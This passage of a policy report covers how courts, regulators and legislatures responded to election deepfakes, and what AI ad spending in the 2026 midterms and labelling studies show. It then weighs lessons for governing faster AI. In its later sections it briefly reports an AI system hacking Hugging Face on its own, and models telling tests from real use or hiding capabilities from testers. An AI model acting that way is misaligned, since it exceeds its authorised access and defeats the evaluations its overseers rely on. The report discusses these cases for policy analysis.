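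Vetoes may also have most of their effect before anyone formally uses one, because officials who expect to lose a vote have little reason to write a draft. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) found that the White House's formal review took only 3% to 9% of the total time for federal rules with large economic effects in the five years it sampled, though it had no data on informal delays. Similarly, only about 10% of the FEC's 434 days fell between the first draft decision and the vote.

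Protection of speech explains reversals better than it explains response times. Federal judges relied on the First Amendment when they ruled against California's ban and the laws in Hawaii and Montana. South Korea and Brazil forbid even labelled deepfakes, and their bans were in force for their 2026 elections. Some reversals had other causes. California's platform law was struck down because of Section 230, and India's ministry backed down after start-ups complained. Speech protections also have not ended every ban in the United States. As far as is known, Minnesota's was still standing 799 days after opponents sued.

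### Penalties and court rulings

In both cases where the response time and the enforcement lag are known, enforcement took longer. For the FCC's ruling, the response took 18 days and enforcement took 652. For South Korea's law, the response took at most 567 days and enforcement took 693. The true gap is probably wider, because the median excludes measures with no known enforcement, such as Texas's 2019 ban.

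Enforcement is slow partly because it can't begin until someone breaks the rule and someone else complains. Officials then have to identify the person responsible and hear a defence. Several American cases were partway through this process by late 2026, including two whose outcomes are not known. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reported that Oregon's Secretary of State was investigating whether an AI-generated campaign video had broken the state's disclosure law. In October, *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (CBS News, 2026) reported on a court case in Colorado.

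Courts could block a law much faster than officials could enforce one. The time from lawsuit to the first ruling against the state was 15 days in California, 133 in Montana and 240 in Hawaii. The median of 133 days is longer than the median response time of 62, so court review was usually slower than the first decision but faster than the first penalty. Final decisions take longer. The judge took 346 days to rule on all of California's ban, and California's appeal over the platform law had been pending for 442 days by December 5, 2026. South Korea's Constitutional Court had been considering a complaint for 430 days.

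Opponents have an advantage here because they can sue before a violation occurs. In Hawaii, they sued over posts they only planned to make, according to the court's decision on FindLaw. The law applied from February of each even-numbered year until the general election, and the court struck it down three days before it was due to resume on February 2, 2026. State and Federal Communications' *Hawaii’s Election Deepfake Law Struck Down* (2026) reports that the injunction is permanent.

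Montana's campaign regulator moved quickly by comparison, writing to the political committee nine days after one candidate's complaint, which AI Challenge Watch dates to April 20, 2026. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that a federal court injunction left the committee free to use AI-generated ads in the 2026 election.

### Were the fastest measures also the weakest?

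The fastest responses were mostly limited in force or scope. Six first decisions came within 53 days of an outside trigger, and three of those (the Munich accord and India's two advisories) carried no penalty. X's correction to Grok fixed one error in its own product. The FCC's ruling had legal force but added no new duty. The board of the political consultants' trade association condemned deceptive AI content in May 2023, at most 60 days after the Republican AI ad, but the Congressional Research Service describes this as a voluntary professional standard.

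California's ban was the only one of the six that created new penalties, and a judge blocked nearly all of it after 15 days. So no measure known to have come within two months of its trigger created a new penalty that lasted. Brazil's ban may be an exception, but the fakes that came before it have no known dates, so its response time is unknown. Candidates who break that ban can lose office, and it stood for 917 days before the court narrowed it.

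Waiting longer did not reliably produce a stronger rule. The FEC took 434 days to produce a statement that does not bind even the commission. South Korea took longer and adopted a severe ban that has lasted more than 1,000 days.

Haste doesn't explain every reversal. It may explain the reversal of India's first advisory, but the judge in California objected to how much speech the state's ban covered, which has little to do with how fast it passed. Judges have blocked election deepfake laws in 3 of 33 states, though most of the other 30 states' laws have never faced a known challenge. *The Persuasion Lab* (2026), an article republished by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented the first challenger of California's ban, is therefore wrong about election deepfakes when it claims in its headline that almost every first-generation state AI law has failed.

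### How long rules usually take

Estimates of how long US federal agencies take to make rules vary widely depending on which rules are counted. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* finds a median of 401 days between an agency's initial notice and the final rule, with 46.3% of rules taking less than a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen.

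Safety and Health Magazine's *Public Citizen* reports an average of 2.4 years for rules with large economic effects, rising to 3.8 years for those finished in 2016. One workplace rule on silica dust took more than 19 years, and rules like it are part of the reason averages are higher than medians. Times also vary by agency. Cato puts the typical time for a significant rule from the federal air pollution office at two and a half years, compared with just over one year for the median rule at the agency that runs Medicare.

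Public Citizen, which filed the FEC petition, found in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* that economically significant rules with an extra round of early public comment took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. The extra round may not be the cause, since agencies probably use it for their hardest rules.

The FEC took 434 days to decide against starting a rule, 33 days longer than Cato's median for completing one. By these standards, that would not be unusually slow for an agency that was writing a rule. The FCC's proposal on broadcast ads had been open for nearly 2.4 years, about the average for a major rule, so the delay alone does not show that the agency had abandoned it. The chairman's earlier opposition is better evidence that it had.

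The quick decisions in the table avoided ordinary rulemaking. US agencies can also shorten it in an emergency. According to a GAO review, they expedited 55 rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, citing "good cause" for 41 of them. This legal exception lets an agency skip the usual advance notice. Interim rules take effect before the public responds, but agencies still asked for comments on 99% of those GAO examined. Neither the FEC nor the FCC used expedited rulemaking for election deepfakes. It would not have helped the FEC, because most commissioners doubted that they had the authority to write broader rules.

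## Whether the delays did harm and whether the rules worked

Many of the rules came too late for the 2024 elections, but researchers who looked for a deepfake that had changed one of those elections found none. Some of them concluded that the danger had been overstated from the start. If so, the delays did little harm. The warnings, new rules and company limits introduced that year may instead have helped contain the danger. The 2026 US midterms complicate both explanations, because campaigns that had hardly used AI video in 2024 spent well over $100 million on ads that used AI.

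### What researchers counted in 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, taken from a list compiled by the magazine WIRED. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated what similar deceptive content would have cost without AI.

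Half of the cases (39) involved no intent to deceive. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to be trying to improve their campaign material rather than spread false stories. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government retaliation.

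The other 39 cases were deceptive, though four of them were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar in each case for no more than a few hundred dollars. The fake Biden call fits this estimate. The magician who made it said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impressionist would have charged more, but probably not enough to deter a consultant who was about to have a company place thousands of calls.

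The cost argument is weaker for the fakes of 2026. A few hundred dollars might buy an edited photograph or a passable imitation of Biden on the phone, but probably not a realistic video of a politician giving a long speech he never gave.

Kapoor and Narayanan also compared deepfakes with "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or by taking real footage out of context. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which collected false claims about the 2024 US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. The ratio was roughly ten to one at an Indian fact-checker and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. A law that covers only AI-made media would miss most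 of these fakes.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only AI-generated content that went viral. It found 27 such pieces during the European elections of 2024 and almost no evidence that they affected the results, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Most of the people who saw the material already agreed with it.

Campaigns elsewhere often used AI for purposes other than fooling people. Kapoor and Narayanan found that deepfakes in India were used more to troll opponents than to spread false information. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, won the presidency after campaigning with AI-made cartoons of himself that made him look likeable. The cartoons were not deepfakes, since nobody could mistake them for recordings, but they may have influenced more voters than many of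 the fakes on WIRED's list.

In Hungary's 2026 election, the governing party, Fidesz, filled its campaign with emotionally charged AI-generated content and lost, according to EDMO's *Hungary’s 2026 election*. Heavy use of AI therefore does not guarantee a win, though Fidesz might have lost by more without it.

### Why small effects are hard to see

Suppose a town has 100,000 voters and 10,000 of them see a fake recording of a candidate. If the recording persuades 200 of them (2%) to switch to the opponent, the gap between the candidates moves by 400 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people could not detect that change, because its margin of error is about 3 points. But the recording would reverse the result if the candidate would otherwise have won by 300 votes.

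The 2024 counts measured how many fakes researchers knew about and, in the Turing Institute's case, how far those fakes had spread. They didn't measure how anyone voted, so none of them could have detected an effect of that size.

The lists were also incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's may have had many gaps, and mention a German Marshall Fund list with 133 entries, though that one began in September 2023. South Korea's election commission, which had staff searching for illegal posts, found 388 made with AI in a single election in April 2024, five times as many as WIRED listed for the whole world. The two figures measure different things, because the Korean count can include many copies of one fake as well as harmless posts by supporters. Still, the difference suggests that the length of a list depends heavily on how hard people look. Such lists are especially likely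 to miss recordings in private chat groups and fakes in local races that few journalists cover.

A deepfake can also do damage without changing a vote. Schiff, a researcher whom PolitiFact interviewed, thought deepfakes had been fairly effective at stirring up hostility between parties and cementing false impressions of candidates. In the same article, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and hurricane relief. Both could be right, since AI images can strengthen a rumour that began without them.

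Kapoor and Narayanan set aside another possible harm, the "liar's dividend", which is the benefit a politician gets from dismissing a real recording as AI-made. Counting fakes cannot measure this harm, because the recording is real.

### Was the threat overstated, or did the rules contain it?

In support of the first view, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting false content in front of voters and finding people willing to believe it have always been harder than making it, and that AI helps much less with either. People are less sceptical of claims that match what they already think, and some will knowingly pass on a falsehood that suits their side. If this is right, more fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. The Turing Institute's finding about who saw the viral content is consistent with that.

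On this view, the FEC's 434-day delay did little damage, and a faster rule might have restricted speech for very little benefit. However, Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally good at reaching voters.

The argument that election deepfakes were contained starts with the fake Biden call, which PolitiFact says stood out "partly because it wasn't repeated". A consultant considering a similar call in autumn 2024 would have known about the $6 million fine and the criminal charges that Steve Kramer faced over the first one. Twenty states had election deepfake laws by then, and ChatGPT was refusing thousands of requests a day for pictures of leading politicians.

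But much of this protection was weak. No state is known to have punished anyone under its election deepfake law, and platforms left up many well-known fakes. India also counts against the view that safeguards contained the harm. Its government and election commission offered only advice in 2024, yet deepfakes were far less common there than cheap fakes. India did have some safeguards, though, because company limits and public warnings reached it too.

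South Korea does not clearly support either account. Its election commission found far more illegal posts in 2025 than in 2024, so even a strict ban did not stop people from making deepfakes. The ban may still have limited how many voters saw them, since the commission asked platforms to delete the posts.

A third explanation for the quiet year is that campaigns were also slow to adopt AI. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Fortune that campaigns adopt new technology cautiously because they worry about ethics and how their own voters will react (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). If that explains 2024, the year was calm largely because the people with the most money to spend on persuasion had not yet adopted the tools, and that calm would be poor evidence that deepfakes are harmless or that the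 rules worked.

Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Counts by state.** If disclosure laws restrain campaigns, then unlabelled deepfakes should be rarer in states that have such laws than in similar states that do not. Researchers would need to search equally hard in both, and to concentrate on ads aimed at one state, because online posts cross borders.
- **Counts by date.** Many laws begin 90 days before a vote. A sharp drop in deepfakes on the day the period starts would be hard to explain without the law.
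- **Records of refused requests.** Companies know how often they reject requests for images of politicians. If they also knew how many of those users went on to make the image with another tool, they could estimate how much the refusals achieved.
- **Surveys of the same voters over time.** Researchers could compare the opinions of people who happened to see a fake with those of similar people who did not, before and after it spread.

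No known published study has done any of these for the 2024 election rules. The 2026 midterms are only a rough substitute, because several things changed at once. More states had laws, the video tools were much better, some companies had loosened their policies, and the FEC could not enforce anything.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project began publishing counts of AI-made ads in May 2026. The totals rose quickly:

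| Date of count or report | Ads found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | At least $19.7 million | Not known |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |
| November 12 | Not known | $187 million | Not known |

The May spending figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September figures come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood reports the October count in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

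The last figure is the latest available. It comes from a short item, Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck credits the journalism institute Poynter but does not say who did the count. It was probably a later count by Wesleyan, because Deck puts spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which matches Wesleyan's estimate of under $50,000 for that year.

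The $187 million spent on known AI ads was only about 1.6% of political ad spending. The total was more than $12 billion, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact in Greenwood (2026), *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*. In Ohio's US Senate race alone, candidates and outside groups spent just over $100 million in two weeks (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026).

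The growth since 2024 is real but hard to measure exactly. The project called its tracking of AI ads "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so its staff may have searched the 2024 ads less thoroughly. Campaigns also always spend more as an election approaches, which explains some of the rise during 2026.

#### What the count includes

The Wesleyan figures cover AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads on broadcast television, streaming television and the internet. Staff looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and information from AdImpact, and checked ads that looked suspicious. The total therefore covers only known AI use in paid advertising, and only some of the ads are deepfakes. Rogelberg notes that an ad might use AI for something as ordinary as a handshake shot that would otherwise have come from stock footage.

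The count misses AI use that nobody noticed, so the project calls it an underestimate. It also leaves out unpaid posts and robocalls, so a repeat of Kramer's scheme in 2026 would not have appeared in these figures. The rise from under $50,000 to $187 million cannot be compared directly with the 78 cases on WIRED's list, because many of those cases were not ads.

#### Fewer labels close to the election

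By early September, 69% of the ads carried no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Sponsors therefore spent about 1.6 times as much on the average unlabelled ad as on the average labelled one. The real share of unlabelled ads was probably higher, because searching for disclaimers makes labelled ads the easiest to find.

The share of ads with a disclaimer fell in the next count, from about 51 of 164 in September to 59 or 60 of 220 in October. If the project only added ads to its list, eight or nine of the 56 additional ads were labelled. Many state laws apply during the last 90 days before a vote, a period that began on August 5, so labels should have become more common if those laws were having much effect. But Wesleyan's staff may have become better at spotting unlabelled ads, and many of the ads may have needed no label where they ran.

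The figures do not show whether disclosure laws work. The ads ran in 34 states, and Greenwood counts 30 states that require some kind of disclaimer. Comparing ads covered by the laws with similar ads that were not covered would be much more informative than a national percentage. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the many undisclosed ads partly to the patchwork of state laws, but ads could go unlabelled under a patchwork either because no law covers them or because the laws are not enforced.

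#### Who used AI, and for what

Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and 88% of the spending, while Democrats paid for 12% of the ads. Ridout suggests that Republican voters were more relaxed about AI because leaders such as President Trump had supported the industry. New rules could be harder to pass because a restriction on AI ads would now hurt Republicans much more than Democrats.

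One of the best-known ads came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas. It showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico replied that Paxton's campaign was lying about him.

This closely resembles the case Public Citizen raised with the FEC in 2023, in which a campaign uses a deepfake to show its opponent saying things the opponent never said. The FEC's delay probably mattered little in 2024, when campaigns spent almost nothing on such ads. Its failure to settle the question mattered more in 2026, when the ads were common and the commission had no quorum. Even so, the commission could not have enforced a 2023 rule for most of the 2026 campaign, though cautious campaign lawyers might still have followed it.

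In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, warned that legislators working on AI would be "addressing yesterday's problems". That seems fair for the FCC's ruling, which dealt with robocalls just before attention moved to video. It is less fair for state disclosure laws, because a law that makes campaigns label their own ads is better suited to the ads of 2026 than to the anonymous fakes that worried people in 2024.

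Public disapproval did little to limit campaigns' use of AI either. In a survey by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. 83% of political professionals told the association that they used AI at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier.

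As of early December, no known study has tested whether the 2026 ads changed votes. Ridout worries that viewers may absorb a false message even when they recognise the ad as AI-made, and that some will respond by believing nothing. Candidates may also have to spend time denying false claims instead of explaining their policies.

### What labels do to viewers

Most state laws rely on labels, so their effect depends on how viewers react to the labels. Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) tested those reactions in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in total, reported in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*. Participants saw a social media post with or without a label. Some labels stated only that AI had generated the content, and others warned that it could mislead people.

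All the labels lowered belief in the posts' claims, but the plain "AI-generated" label hardly changed people's willingness to share them. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point that people sometimes pass on things they do not quite believe because they like the message. Such a label might protect the person who sees it from being misled but do little to slow the post's spread.

Labels also make people doubt accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants trusted headlines less if they carried an "AI-generated" label, even when the headline was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect. Many participants seemed to assume that the "AI-generated" label meant AI had done all the work.

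Honest campaigns have a reason to avoid labels. A candidate who uses AI for a background shot in a truthful ad may lose some of the audience's trust by disclosing it, while a dishonest rival who says nothing loses none unless someone enforces the law. This problem is worse under laws that cover any use of AI than under laws that require labels only on deceptive depictions of real people.

Both studies showed people a label and asked for an immediate reaction, so they probably show how labels work when viewers notice them. Someone half-watching television may miss a line of small text. The experiments also measured belief in specific claims, but attack ads often work by creating a general impression. Few viewers would think that Talarico had really used a crayon on a Bible, with or without a label, but the picture might still affect how they saw him.

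Warnings that content may mislead seem better suited to discouraging people from sharing it, but they are harder to put into law. Whether an advertiser used AI is a fairly simple question of fact, but a warning requires someone to judge whether the ad is misleading, and American courts are reluctant to let governments make that judgment about political speech. Meta used to leave that judgment to outside fact-checkers in the United States, but announced in January 2025 that it would end the program.

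## What the record suggests about governing faster AI developments

Election deepfakes were easy to foresee. The harm was a familiar kind of deception, its targets complained quickly, and everyone knew the date of the next vote. Even so, many institutions took months to decide anything and years to penalise anyone. They may be slower still with AI risks that are harder to see and develop faster.

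That inference is both that institutions will take more days to respond and that AI will change more while they do. AI could change more even if institutions took as long as before. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of task that AI can complete grew about tenfold during the 434 days the FEC spent on its petition. If the doubling time fell by half, the same 434 days would cover growth of about a hundredfold, because halving the doubling time squares the growth. Nobody has shown that it has fallen that far, although METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as before makes some fall plausible.

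If AI speeds up, institutions will fall further behind unless they speed up too. Other institutions could take longer to adapt than election institutions did if elections were an unusually easy case, or less time if elections were an unusually hard one.

### Why elections may have been an easy case

Someone who fakes a candidate's voice wants voters to hear it, so the fake can be discovered quickly. The New Hampshire attorney general's office heard about the fake Biden calls the morning after they went out. *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) describes a similar case in Slovakia, where a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing electoral fraud spread shortly before the 2023 election and was quickly debunked.

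The developer is often the first to learn of other AI risks, and may be the only one. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know which safety problems arose while they built a model and how it did on internal tests, but keep much of this private. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so even the developer can miss a dangerous capability. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

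Visibility seems to be the biggest difference between deepfakes and other AI risks, since nobody can respond to a problem they have not heard of. Response times measured from the first known incident also leave out the period when the problem was hidden, so they can look short even if the real delay was long.

Deadlines helped too, most clearly in Brazil, where the law sets when the electoral court must issue its rules. The European Commission's investigation of TikTok has no deadline and remains unfinished. Most AI risks have no equivalent of election day, but that may not matter much where the people in charge disagree, since election day did little to speed up the FEC or Congress.

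None of the bills in Congress on election deepfakes became law, even though legislators were likely targets of deepfakes and should have been unusually keen to act.

Existing law mattered more. The FCC could rule within 18 days because a 1991 statute already restricted artificial voices, and some other AI problems have similar laws to build on. After an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a legal advocacy group and a law firm sued OpenAI under a California law on computer access. They argue that the system's autonomy is no defence, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is much harder to name an existing law that would cover a model hiding a capability from its testers.

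### Why elections may have been a hard case

US courts protect political speech more strongly than almost anything else, and judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in three states. A rule about how companies test or secure their models would probably raise fewer speech problems, so it might be less likely to be overturned. That doesn't mean it would be adopted faster, because most of the delay came before any judge was involved.

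Party deadlock was a bigger obstacle, at least at the FEC, where each party holds half the seats. Few regulators are split this way, but the parties also disagree about AI outside elections. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse over AI in September 2026, with President Trump opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the House AI task force's earlier proposals, which Congress had not yet voted on.

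Election regulators are also weak by design in some countries, and financial regulators can often do more. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Britain's conduct rules for senior managers at financial firms, who can be penalized for breaking them. A bank's misuse of AI might therefore get a faster response than a deepfake did. In the United States, no comparable federal regulator oversees the companies that build the most advanced models, and in late 2026 the government was relying on a voluntary accord.

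Officials may also have been slow because deepfakes did little visible damage in 2024. A serious accident could make them act faster, as US agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but any rules meant to prevent that accident would come too late.

On balance, elections look like the easier case, mainly because the harm was visible and some old laws already covered it. The gap between institutions and AI will vary by problem. Institutions could respond faster to AI fraud in banking than they did to deepfakes in elections, and much more slowly to a dangerous capability that only its developer knows about.

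In a survey of experts on European AI policy, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) found that 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years. Only about a third thought it likely that the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act would prove itself. Some of the delays described here probably shaped these opinions, so they are not independent evidence that governments will fall behind.

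### Act early, rely on general laws, or regulate with AI?

Bengio and colleagues observe, without recommending a policy, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not measure.

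*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues for acting before every risk is definitively proven. It recommends that institutions use the best evidence available, state what they are unsure of, watch the results and revise their controls. Public Citizen took a similar position in 2023 when it asked the FEC for a specific rule. Its petition now looks far-sighted, given how common AI ads became in 2026.

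But early rules can also fail to achieve their purpose. Rules in Idaho and Washington named a technique that soon became dated, and India's technology ministry dropped its main demand within two weeks. Acting early seems safest where the institution can easily revise its rules, as Brazil's electoral court can.

Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, would rather legislators wrote narrow laws against deception, whatever tool the deceiver uses. If a law defines AI narrowly, they argue, a liar can switch to a different program, while a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing. Their preferred laws would:

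- target concrete harms, such as lies about when or how to vote
- require proof that someone knowingly lied and meant to deceive voters
- apply only just before an election
- concentrate on campaigns, political committees and paid consultants.

A law like this would not need rewriting each time the technology changed, so it would matter less that legislatures are slow. Calvet-Bademunt also opposes rushing to ban deepfakes and points out that fraud and defamation laws remain available. By this account, AI had little effect on the 2024 elections, even though the AI Act did not yet apply and many US states had no AI election law. Calvet-Bademunt accepts that a lack of data made the effect hard to assess and that better technology could change the conclusion.

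The evidence for narrow, general laws is mixed. Gardner and Cleland cite Texas's 2019 deepfake law, which is still on the books, but they acknowledge that it has not faced a challenge like the one in California. It has led to no known conviction. Technology-neutral laws can also fail on other details. In New Hampshire, prosecutors relied on older laws, and Steve Kramer won an acquittal after his lawyers argued that those laws did not fit the facts, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot.

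Requiring proof of intent would be another problem outside elections. The requirement is reasonable for punishing a political consultant. But if an AI system breaks into a computer without instructions, there may be no one who intended it, and the developer would not be liable under such a law.

Some researchers want regulators to use AI themselves. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose AI secures permits for an infrastructure project so fast that the people displaced by the project cannot respond democratically. The paper suggests that AI representatives could negotiate for the public, guided by a structured record of what people value and why. An earlier trial tested one way to build such a record, and 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

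That trial concerned how a chatbot should handle difficult personal questions, which is very different from regulating an industry. Edelman and colleagues describe their general approach as "still mostly theoretical". They also warn that a simpler AI regulator, which guesses what people would approve based on their past preferences, would lack accountability.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts that regulators will need AI tools to keep up but calls it dangerous to hand decisions over to AI without clear rules. It looks for those rules in US administrative law, which already deals with how much power Congress may give to expert agencies and how closely courts should check their decisions.

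In the election cases, AI could have saved time on some steps. It could have quickly summarised the 2,000 public comments the FEC received, and South Korea's election officials already use software to find deepfakes. But the FEC's main problem was disagreement among its members, and faster drafting would not have produced the fourth vote it needed to act.

### Ways to respond faster

Standing authority to interpret existing law has the best record, based on the FCC's ruling and the European Commission's guidelines for platforms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains how this can work when a rule states only the outcome a company must achieve. Published guidance on how to comply makes such a seemingly absolute rule much more manageable, and the regulator can update the guidance without new legislation.

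This authority has limits. The FCC could not apply a law about phone calls to fake videos online, and a later commission could withdraw the ruling as easily as the first one adopted it. The FEC had the same kind of power, but it was of little use because the commissioners could not agree on how to use it.

Another option is to revise the rules before each event, as Brazil does before each election. Its electoral court took 77 days to complete the 2026 revision. For AI in general, the obvious event would be a new model release. But OpenAI has released a new version number about every 79 days, so a regulator working at Brazil's pace would have to start its next revision almost as soon as it finished the last. Revising the rules on a fixed date each year would be more practical, though they could then lag by nearly three of METR's doublings.

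Legislators can also set triggers, so that a duty or a review starts automatically when a specified event occurs. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top rating for policy review to laws that tie reviews to specific technological advances. No election body in these cases is known to have used such a trigger. The closest example is the size threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which left out some companies whose tools could make the fakes.

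How well a trigger works therefore depends on what it measures. A trigger based on AI's capabilities would also be hard to rely on because tests stop working as models improve. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a legal duty that started at, say, 40 hours might have started too late or not at all.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same idea to individual AI agents. The person responsible for an agent writes clauses in advance about what it may do, and software checks each proposed act against them before it happens. One person can then oversee far more acts than they could approve one at a time. But the clauses do not limit acts their author failed to foresee, much as the accord technology companies signed in Munich did not cover Grok's false text about ballot deadlines.

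Expiry dates do less to speed up a first response. They might persuade hesitant legislators to pass a rule sooner, and they keep a poor rule from lasting indefinitely. But when measures have expired, protection has often ended with them. After Massachusetts's short-lived deepfake law lapsed, Calvet-Bademunt listed the state in March 2025 among those still considering a ban. The Munich accord ended in 2024 with no known replacement. Expiry is especially risky at a deadlocked institution. If the FEC's interpretive rule had been due to expire in the summer of 2026, the commission would have had no quorum to renew it.

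### The White House accord

Voluntary pledges can be made very quickly, as the Munich accord was, but that accord gave outsiders no right to check whether its signatories kept their promises. A September 2026 accord on advanced AI tests whether deadlines and auditors can make a pledge work better.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to the accord at the White House. Duball reports that the Hugging Face hack set off the push for it. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to stop models from hacking into other systems, to accept outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying the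 companies would be "policing each other".

The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed to some on December 3, 65 days later, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Days after the accord |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 93 |
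| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | 93 |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 93 |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 124 |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 124 |

This is fast compared with the election cases. The last deadline falls slightly less than one METR doubling time after the signing, whereas the EU's deepfake labeling rules took effect 780 days after the AI Act was signed. But the companies did not have to wait for a legislature, and they agreed to much less. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would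 reduce the risks.

As of December 6, 2026, none of the deadlines had passed, so nobody could say whether the companies would meet them. The companies could easily keep several of the promises without changing much. Some already had safety teams. The board committees need only "aim" to meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards are internal, so each company seems free to decide what counts as enough.

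The promise to hire auditors is the clearest improvement on Munich, but it is still only a promise, and Stan notes that no date has been set for them to finish. The accord named no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). It is also unknown what standard the auditors will apply, how much they will see, or whether they will publish their findings. The standard matters because uncertainty about it led TikTok's auditor to give no opinion on how that company had handled risks. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about a loophole in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's company sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

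The task force may do more to help officials see problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force is building a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other problems. Its leaders said they would not tolerate delayed notification, but they are not known to have set a penalty for it. If companies use the system, officials could learn of hidden problems much sooner.

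The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027, twelve days after the companies' last deadline, so the task force will have little time to check whether the companies kept their promises before it must decide what should follow.
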